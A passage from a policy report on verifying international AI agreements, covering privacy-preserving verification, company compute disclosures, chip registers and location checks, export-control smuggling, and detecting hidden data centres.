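To repeat a job, the verifier's computer needs the model's weights and the customer's request. To repeat part of a training run, it also needs the code and data. A careless verification system would therefore give a rival the know-how whose spread makes critics doubt that agreements can work. The same trade-off between transparency and security limited earlier arms treaties. Here, engineers must design the check to report its result without revealing the weights, request, code or data.

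The cable device that Cankaya and colleagues designed shows how this might be done. The operator doesn't want the verifier's equipment to send out anything except hashes, and the verifier doesn't want the operator to falsify them. Neither would trust a chip the other had made, and no known inspection method can prove that a complex chip contains nothing malicious. The design avoids this problem by using optical splitters, simple components without electronics that divide a beam of light in two. One beam goes to the verifier and the other to the operator, who can confirm that it carries the expected hashes and nothing else.

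The reruns need a place that both sides trust. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report from July 2025, Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, inspect and guard together. Encrypted records would go in, the verifier's secret tests would run on them, and only the results would come out. The researchers consider rules on data-centre computing unverifiable today, but think that combining the neutral centre with verification hardware in ordinary data centres could make them verifiable "within a few years if serious efforts are made".

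Harack and colleagues reach this conclusion on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can spread training across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies run sensitive work on the chips that inspectors need to check. They also point out that earlier research judging AI verification politically infeasible, including Vaynman and Volpe's, did not examine methods that protect privacy. This point is a good reply to the "dead zone" argument, because an inspector who learns only whether a job was permitted would be checking AI much as the sensor at the factory gate checked missiles.

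The reply depends on security that nobody has yet demonstrated against a hostile intelligence agency. Some of Nvidia's chips already have "confidential computing" features, which let two parties run an agreed program without seeing each other's data. But Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design the version on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. They also acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of installing the network hardware at scale. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". A neutral data centre would also be a very attractive target for spies, since it would hold samples of both sides' most valuable models in one building. Small audit rooms at each operator's own site, under joint guard, would at least avoid keeping all the samples together.

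Moving the check into a sealed facility takes time, which brings back Daley's problem of finding a forbidden model too late. To solve this, Harack and colleagues propose locking new models with two keys. Equipment in the data centre would encrypt the finished weights so that reading them required both the operator's key and the verifier's. The verifier would release its key only after the model had passed. An operator whose model failed would have paid for a training run and received a file it couldn't open. This only works if no unencrypted copy can leave the building first, so it needs the same control of cables and doors as the other methods.

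Mathematical proofs could reduce the need for a shared facility. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, a prototype with which a company can commit to a particular model and then prove that the model produced a given answer. The method belongs to a family of proofs that can keep the weights secret. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify pacing requirements. Their overhead is still high, at 70 to 95 times according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. If that overhead is all computing, proving every answer would be impractical, but proving a random one in a thousand would add only 7 to 9.5 percent to the computing needed.

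A verifier that accepts statistical evidence can use methods that need less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that checks a model's internal calculations in milliseconds instead of minutes. It relies on the observation that two models with sufficiently different outputs must also differ in their internal calculations. Both kinds of proof show where an answer came from, but not that the chips did nothing else, so the verifier would still have to account for the remaining chip time.

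Military computing is the hardest case because even a building's location can be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine before the owner moved them to an undisclosed place. They also advise states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors who come to count chips don't also see weapons research. This separation costs much less to arrange while a site is being planned than after the building is full.

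The Oxford forecast of "a few years" therefore looks plausible but unproven. In the 17 months since the forecast, small research teams have built several of the pieces, and the subject has attracted more people. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. But much work remains to get from a sensor on a laboratory chip to a system that two rival governments have attacked, repaired and accepted.

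### What companies could disclose sooner

Auditors could start with companies, which are easier to inspect than states because courts can punish them for lying. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for pacing AI needs a reliable account of how companies use their compute. An auditor would have to check the declared uses and rule out hidden ones, the same two tasks that Baker and colleagues set for verification between states.

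A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed a detailed procedure. Each company would log every job's chip-hours, chip type and user, along with the model, code or data involved. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. In an example disclosure, 64 percent of the compute goes to research to make models more capable, 19 percent goes to serving customers, and 7 percent is idle.

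The second part of the proposal is a cap on research that makes models more capable. In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly accelerates its own improvement, by about a year. They say they are not very confident in any given detail.

Dean and Larsen do not expect the basic procedure to survive a real slowdown, when companies would have much more reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even under significant pressure. If this means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent, or 40 percent more than the cap allows. That would be a serious violation, but still only a third of the 64 percent in the example. The same error would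 make a cap of 60 percent almost meaningless for that company, so a drastic slowdown would be easier to verify than a mild one.

The estimate assumes, among other things, that auditors can see all the compute a company uses and recognise what it is for. Dean and Larsen worry most about computing done elsewhere and research recorded in the wrong category, partly because both can happen without anyone explicitly lying. Auditors also need to check idle time, because the 7 percent in the example, if accepted without checking, would already exceed the 5 percent that Clymer's standard leaves unexplained.

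To discourage false labels, each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, sampled in proportion to their compute. If 10 percent of that compute were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 1 percent were, the chance would be 26 percent. Someone would still have to recognise that the label was false, which may be difficult when the same experiment improves both safety and capability. Dean and Larsen would count such mixed work as capability research.

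Renting also complicates inspections. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. An inspection of one building might therefore cover several AI developers, and auditing any one of them might involve buildings owned by several companies. Renting could also help the auditor, who could compare a developer's log with its suppliers' bills.

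A government that signed a treaty could adopt the same categories, but it would be much harder to audit because it could order a company to keep a second, false set of records, and no domestic court would punish the company for obeying. The disclosure would serve as its declaration, and the other side would need taps, reruns and chip counts to test it.

The categories would also be harder for inspectors to check than a limit in FLOP. Lifland argues that delaying large training runs while research continues would let unused improvements in methods pile up. These could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when training resumed, and other states could steal them in the meantime. Slowing that research would require a limit on experiments, and inspectors would have to judge what each experiment was for. They would probably need to read research code, which a rival government has strong reasons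 to keep from them. The United States and China will probably be able to check each other's compliance with a limit on the size of training runs well before they can do so for a limit on research.

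## Tracking chips and building checks into them

Taps, reruns and chip counts work only on chips inside a declared data centre. A state could keep some of its chips elsewhere, or move them after the inspectors leave, so the parties also need a way to track the chips. Public debate often treats three different tools for this as one. A register lists which chips exist and who is responsible for each. A location check tests whether a chip is at its registered location. A limit on function prevents a chip from doing certain work. A state that accepts a register may still object to limits on function.

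The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, also groups some of these tools under one term. It would require "chip security mechanisms" on exported AI chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, these may include export certificates, periodic location checks and software that authenticates the chip.

### A register of chips

Few companies make AI chips, so a register can begin at the factory. The manufacturer records a serial number for each chip. Every later holder, such as a packaging plant, server maker, distributor or data centre, reports receiving the chip and passing it on. If a distributor reports sending 1,000 chips and the data centre reports receiving 900, inspectors know where to start looking for the other 100. States joining the agreement would declare the chips they already own.

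*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) recommends relying mainly on chip tracking, because secret data centres may be hard to find and each one matters less once training can be spread over many sites.

Researchers have already assembled a rough register from public information. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold another 1.12 million, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Chips appear much harder to locate than to trace to an owner. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total, although it looked only for large facilities.

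The size of an official register would depend on the smallest group of chips the agreement covered. The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose would monitor groups of 16 or more H100s, the number in two ordinary servers. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison start at the equivalent of about 100 and 1,000 H100s.

### Confirming where a chip is

A register contains only what people have reported. To test an entry, a verifier can visit the site or make the chip prove that it is near a known place. The second method, usually called ping-based or delay-based location verification, works like this:

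1. The verifier sets up trusted "landmark" servers in data centres around the world.
2. A landmark sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret stored in the hardware that no other chip has, and sends it back.
4. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the exchange took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so

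maximum distance ≈ 100 km × reply time in milliseconds.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Even China's southern island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. These figures assume the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals are faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would allow for 600 kilometres, which still rules out China.

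A cheat can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip, or at least its key, is nearby. A busy network also causes delays, so a slow reply proves little, and the verifier would repeat the test and use the fastest result. Satellite navigation is more precise but less suitable. Its signals often can't get through data-centre walls, and a cheat can imitate them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

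Low precision matters more for a treaty than for export controls. An export official wants to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. Under a treaty between the United States and China, most Chinese-owned chips would legitimately be in China, and the verifier would want to know which building they were in. An unexplained delay of one millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance, enough that the verifier could not tell a declared site near Beijing from a secret one in the next city.

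A treaty would therefore need more local checks, such as a landmark inside each declared site, along with seals and cameras. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together. To move one unnoticed, someone would have to move the whole group.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) compares the main tracking methods on whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four requirements. Video inspections, chips returned by post, inventory software and satellite navigation fell short on security. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that CSET's team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than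 delay-based checks. CSET still warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

One shortcoming is that a chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected, which rules out chips stored in a warehouse or running in a military data centre with no outside connection. The bill in Congress would allow on-site audits for disconnected sites, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund.

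Estimates of the cost differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, put the cost of setting up a software system and running it for several years at less than $1 million. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The $1 million figure probably leaves out most of the work of following up suspicious results.

### Making a chip report or limit its work

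The private key that signs a chip's location reply can also sign a report on how the chip has been used. The chip counts the operations it has performed, or calculates a hash of the model it is running, adds its serial number and the time, and signs the result. The operator can pass the report on but can't alter it without invalidating the signature. The report lets the verifier see what the chip has done without giving anyone the power to stop the chip.

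A renewable licence does give someone that power. Under offline licensing, a regulator issues a small signed file that specifies a chip and how much work it may do. The operator loads the file, using a portable drive if the site is offline. The chip checks the signature and counts its own work. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence.

An H100 performs about 10²¹ operations in 30 days at the practical rate, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use up 100,000 monthly licences of that size. The issuer would know in advance how much computing a state could do, and a smuggled chip would become useless within a month, when its licence expired. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) also mentions a "fixed set" design, which stops a chip from joining a large cluster by restricting which other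 chips it can connect to.

Ammann helped design a more ambitious device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A secure processor would sit beside the AI chip, monitor the data going in and out, and block work that breaks the rules. It might, for example, pause training until the model passed a required safety test. The parties could later change the rules through software updates, but only if enough of them signed the update. A protective enclosure would disable the chip if someone tried to open it.

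The design would check compliance on the chips themselves, so the operator would not have to send details of its work to a rival. But a single chip cannot measure the size of a whole training run, so enforcing a limit in FLOP would require the processors on thousands of chips to combine their counts reliably.

### What is ready now

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide published by IAPS (Avellar, 2026), describes simple checks that exporters, officials or independent auditors could introduce in about a year. Delay-based checks would flag chips that seemed to be in the wrong place, and a video call or visit would follow. Exporters would search company records for hidden owners before a sale and compare the customer's declared use with its actual business. Avellar warns that a cheat could stage a video inspection or fake it with AI, and that checks on a buyer's identity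 can't show what happens after the sale.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff privately responded to the requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Still, given the demonstration, the industry's real concerns seem likely to be cost and sales.

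| Tool | State of development | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count and identify chips | Available | None (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Register that starts at the factory | Partial public records | Technically feasible today (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| Delay-based location check | Prototype on H100s | About a year (Avellar) |
| FlexHEG added to existing chips | Design | Under two years to design and test (Scher and Thiergart, in 2024) |
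| Built-in checks that withstand a hostile state | Probably needs new chips | Years of research (Scher and Thiergart) |

The FlexHEG estimate is two years old, and in July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described proposals for keeping monitored chips within the rules as "not yet finalized".

Their paper is the most systematic attempt to work out which parts of a complete system would fail first. They compared eight proposals and divided the task into three: bringing every new chip under control, stopping controlled chips from breaking the rules, and finding chips that are already hidden. They judge that today's technology is enough for the first, because the parties could track each chip from the factory and, in the worst case, halt production at the few plants that matter. They think the second is achievable too, since inspectors could always switch a site off.

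Both tasks would get more expensive if smaller groups of chips became dangerous, but in their view both would still be possible because the system tracks each chip individually. They expect verification to fail at finding hidden chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. They also don't examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which is a very large omission when considering a treaty between those two states.

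They also exclude ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards. A gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has roughly a sixth of the computing power of an H100, less memory, and none of the fast links that large training runs normally use, so it would be a poor substitute today. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect training methods that need less communication to make such cards more useful. It would be hard to run a register of everyone who owns a gaming computer, and justifying one would be more difficult still.

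### What smuggling shows about tracking today

Export controls offer the best evidence of how well anyone tracks chips now. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. That is about 466,000 physical chips, because newer chips count as more than one H100. If they were all in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under five days.

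The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for doubtful allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. It is reassuring that the two results roughly agree, but for the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of the smuggling, and it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

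Other evidence points to smuggling on a similar scale. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled over the same period. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

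Even the manufacturer can struggle to say where its chips are. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia servers, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) recounts that Nvidia found about 86,000 when it audited the company at the US government's request. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't said how many those warehouses held. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Delay-based checks would have quickly identified the chips that were running, but would have missed any that were sitting unused in a warehouse.

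### Rented chips and the November rule

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. Renting was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out rented chips. Grunewald calculates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

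The United States tightened its export controls on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, wants to stop companies from using "remote computing arrangements" in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments (BIS press release, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

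The law firm gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At the practical rate, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a leading model.

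It also adds together data centres that operate as one, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between linked sites. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

A location check would do little to enforce the rule on renting, because a rented chip stays in its permitted location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the broader objection that a chip's location is informative only in context. This objection is sound, and it is a reason to combine location checks with customer records, which an agreement could require data centres to share.

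### What Congress may require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By mid-November, negotiators were considering whether to include it and two other chip-security bills in the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had already passed their own versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The final text is due in December.

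The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Commerce could choose delay-based checks or settle for "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" visits need not be random, and a smuggler who knows the date can prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is simple and nuclear inspectors have long acted on it.

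The bill would not create a licensing system for running chips. CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a "kill switch". The bill would therefore help test location checks for a future treaty, but not limits on chip function.

### Tracking with and without consent

Smuggling is a poor test of how tracking would work under a treaty, because American officials can't inspect data centres in China. Epoch AI notes that selling a restricted chip isn't illegal there. The agency responsible for enforcement also has a small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar. Smugglers can resell chips for perhaps one and a half to two times the original price, and many smugglers are outside the jurisdiction of American courts. In the earlier formula, this means a large gain from cheating and a small loss.

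If China consented to tracking under an agreement, it would declare its chips and admit inspectors, and it could punish companies that hid chips. If a chip didn't respond to a location check, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

Location checks that catch many smugglers may still be inadequate against a state. CSET and Avellar consider the checks worthwhile if they raise smugglers' costs and produce leads for investigators, but a government planning to break a treaty could afford the extra cost and block the investigation.

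Past smuggling would also complicate the first declaration. The United States couldn't tell whether China had declared all its smuggled chips, because Epoch AI's low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies might hesitate to declare them for fear of exposing their suppliers to prosecution, so the agreement would probably need an amnesty.

### Old chips and tampering

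Millions of chips already in use have no built-in checks strong enough for a treaty. Software can add delay-based location checks to some of them, and inspectors can attach outside devices to others. The remaining chips would matter less as companies bought new ones. If the world's computing power doubled every year, chips sold before a new requirement would provide half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. But a hidden stock of old chips could still do as much work as before, so the parties would have to declare and monitor old chips too.

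A feature built into a chip may not keep working once an adversary has the chip. Scher and Thiergart regard the private key as the main weakness of location checks, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. If an attacker has to open each chip separately, cheating on a large scale is slow and expensive, but a mistake in a shared design could expose every chip of that type at once.

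Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that manufacturers have protected security processors with tamper-resistant enclosures for more than 20 years. That is encouraging, although few of those processors spent years in the possession of a hostile government with a strong reason to break them.

Inspectors could also test the location system by visiting a random sample of chips. If 5 percent of the chips weren't where their replies indicated, a sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those. This only works if inspectors can ask to see a particular chip at short notice.

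### The fear of back doors

A function that lets a foreign government monitor or disable a chip looks like a back door to the owner. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors, kill switches or spyware.

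China later restricted imports of the H20. It is unclear how far it did so out of fear of sabotage and how far to promote Chinese chips.

The fear is much more reasonable for some functions than for others. A signed reply to a location check reveals roughly where a chip is, which matters for a secret military site, but it does not let anyone switch the chip off. If chips need a licence to keep running, a rival that controls renewals could shut down hospitals, banks and weapons research in a crisis by refusing to renew it.

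Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse answer that the parties should publish the whole FlexHEG design and require several of them to approve any change in the rules. This would stop one government from secretly adding a new restriction, but it doesn't solve the problem with licences. If both governments must sign each renewal, either can shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, each can renew its own licences and the limit can't be enforced. A neutral body could issue the licences instead. They could also renew automatically unless both governments objected, but then a government that cheated could keep its chips running by not objecting.

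Publishing the design would not prove that a factory had followed it, either. A simple device outside the chip, like the optical splitters Cankaya and colleagues propose, would probably be easier for both sides to accept. For a first agreement, a register, visits and location checks look much more realistic than remote control over a rival's computers.

### Chips made in China

An American requirement to build checks into Nvidia's products would not cover chips that Chinese companies design and make. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that those companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent. American tracking could speed up the shift to Chinese chips if it made Nvidia's less attractive.

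Some Chinese-designed chips are made in factories outside China. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Whoever runs a chip register would therefore have to confirm who was really ordering chips, as well as count the chips leaving the factory.

An agreement could cover Chinese chips in ways an export rule can't. China could declare its chip factories and let inspectors compare their output with the register, and the United States could accept the same for chips made on its territory. Each country could build location checks into its own chips to a shared standard, and devices on the cables and power supply could work with any brand of chip.

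Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory for the most advanced chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. China could much more easily understate the output of a known factory. To catch this, inspectors would need access to production records, silicon wafer deliveries and the proportion of chips that fail testing. Chinese manufacturers have strong commercial reasons to keep this information secret.

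## Finding hidden data centres and scattered chips

A cheating state can use chips that a factory leaves out of its records only if it has somewhere to run them. Inspectors can test a declared data centre with taps and reruns, but the site can pass every test while the forbidden run takes place in another province. Baker and colleagues also ask verifiers to rule out undeclared sites, which is probably the harder half of the task, since inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about.

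### What a state would have to hide

| To hide | What others might notice |
|---|---|
| Chips | Gaps between factory, customs and sales records |
| Power | A new substation, unexplained demand on the grid, or fuel deliveries to private generators |
| Cooling | Cooling towers, chillers or warm water |
| Construction | Earthworks, cranes and lorries |
| Staff | Builders, technicians or researchers who talk |

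Other governments can look for some of these traces from outside. Satellites can photograph building work and cooling equipment. Infrared cameras may pick out a building whose temperature hardly changes between day and night because its chips run constantly. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind, and that it may be mistaken for a factory. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement and rely more on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

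Epoch AI has mapped many American data centres by combining satellite images with building permits and other local legal documents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A state building in secret would publish no permits, so this success is weak evidence of how easily anyone could find a site its owner wanted to hide.

It would be hard to run a large site with very few people. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). At the same rate per chip, a site with 8,000 chips would have nearly four interruptions a day. Technicians often have to fix such faults by hand, for instance by unplugging a network connector and plugging it back in.

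### How big the site would be

Larger runs leave more to notice. An H100 running at the practical rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 8,000 chips for a year, and a run of 10²⁴ takes about 80. Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads.

| Run finished in a year | H100s | Power | What shows from outside |
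|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 1.1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 11 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a fairly small building |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 110 MW | A large industrial site with a major electricity supply |

The cooling equipment in the first three rows is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. They note that 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres, while cooling towers are normally found at much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A row of cooling towers beside a small building would therefore look odd to an analyst, whereas a site with 100 chips has no such feature.

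Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. This figure is based on one test, in which Clymer's data-centre classifier recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a small sample. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

A year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP sits almost exactly at this limit, so small changes in the assumptions matter:

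- Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per chip, which gives 8 megawatts. Teague and colleagues allow about 1.5, which gives 12.
- Training with less precise numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed and halves the number of chips.
- A state willing to wait two years needs half as many chips. One that wants the model in three months needs 32,000 chips and about 45 megawatts.
- Newer chips do more work per watt. One of Nvidia's 120-kilowatt racks of 72 GB200 chips has a theoretical speed of 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, a year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 3,500 chips in 49 racks. They would use 6 megawatts before cooling.

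With current chips, a patient state could probably do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at a site that satellites might miss. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take half a rack. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed size, with ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellites would help substantially in enforcing the highest ceiling but hardly at all in enforcing the lowest.

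Electricity records become less useful at about the same scale. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to check one by one. A load of 0.1 megawatts does not stand out among millions of medium-sized commercial customers. The method also depends on the utility handing over its records, and a state hiding a data centre could forbid that or generate the power on site.

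Even good satellite screening would leave many buildings to check. If analysts screened 100,000 industrial buildings for one hidden data centre and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, they would have about 1,000 suspect sites, far more than any treaty is likely to let inspectors visit in a year. They would need a tip, or a gap in the chip records, to shorten the list.

### Data centres under water

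The sea seems an obvious place to hide a data centre, since it would conceal the building and supply the cooling. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a model there with 100,000 H100s. They found that supplying the power would be feasible too, because undersea cables already carry far more than the 150 to 200 megawatts required.

Repairs are the main obstacle to running a hidden data centre under water. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a sealed capsule on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Less than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, but nobody could repair those that did until the capsule came up. The nitrogen in the capsule helped protect the servers, but it would not prevent faults in the optical links that a large training run depends on. A state would need many spare chips and connections, or a way to make repairs under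 water.

Once an underwater data centre was running, its heat would probably go unnoticed except in shallow, calm water. Microphones might pick up its noise, but analysts would struggle to identify the source. Construction would be much easier to spot. Building the capsules requires similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables, and they normally broadcast their positions.

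Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely build the data centre underground or disguise it as another kind of industrial site. Construction is a good time to look for these sites too, although a state could finish building before it signed an agreement. Archived satellite images would help in that case, because analysts who received a tip could check what had happened at the site years earlier.

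### How much inspectors would find, and how soon

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, is fairly optimistic about finding chips. Its Plan A scenario imagines the United States and China jointly regulating AI, and estimates that they could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the other chips. (The blog's author contributed some of the writing to Plan A.)

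Koopmanschap and Barten are more worried. They expect about a million chips, 5 percent of the world's total, to stay untraced. They think that if a state actively tried to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, nobody could rule out that it existed, although a site with 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

Even the optimistic estimate, in Plan A, leaves room for the hidden sites that worry Koopmanschap and Barten. The missing 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 of today's chips. If each matched an H100, they could perform nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, almost 40 times a ceiling of 10²⁶.

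They differ mainly over how much this matters. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten count detection as successful only if it finds every site above the threshold. Missing 1.5 percent of the chips might be acceptable if a treaty is meant to stop either country from overtaking the other, but not if it is meant to prevent anyone from training a model above some dangerous size.

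Finding a site after the model is finished may be too late. In the earlier example, where a 25 percent chance of discovery was enough to deter cheating, monitors would need about a 2.4 percent chance each month of noticing a year-long run, or about 9 percent each month for a three-month run. The shorter run is harder to catch, but finishing in three months instead of a year takes four times as many chips. That would make the site for a 10²⁶ FLOP run big enough for satellites to find, though a 10²⁴ FLOP run would still need only about 320 chips.

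Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates how long a cheat would be prepared to wait. A very slow run is pointless if someone who starts later, with better chips, better methods and more money, will finish a better model first. The longest sensible run is therefore

T = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending).

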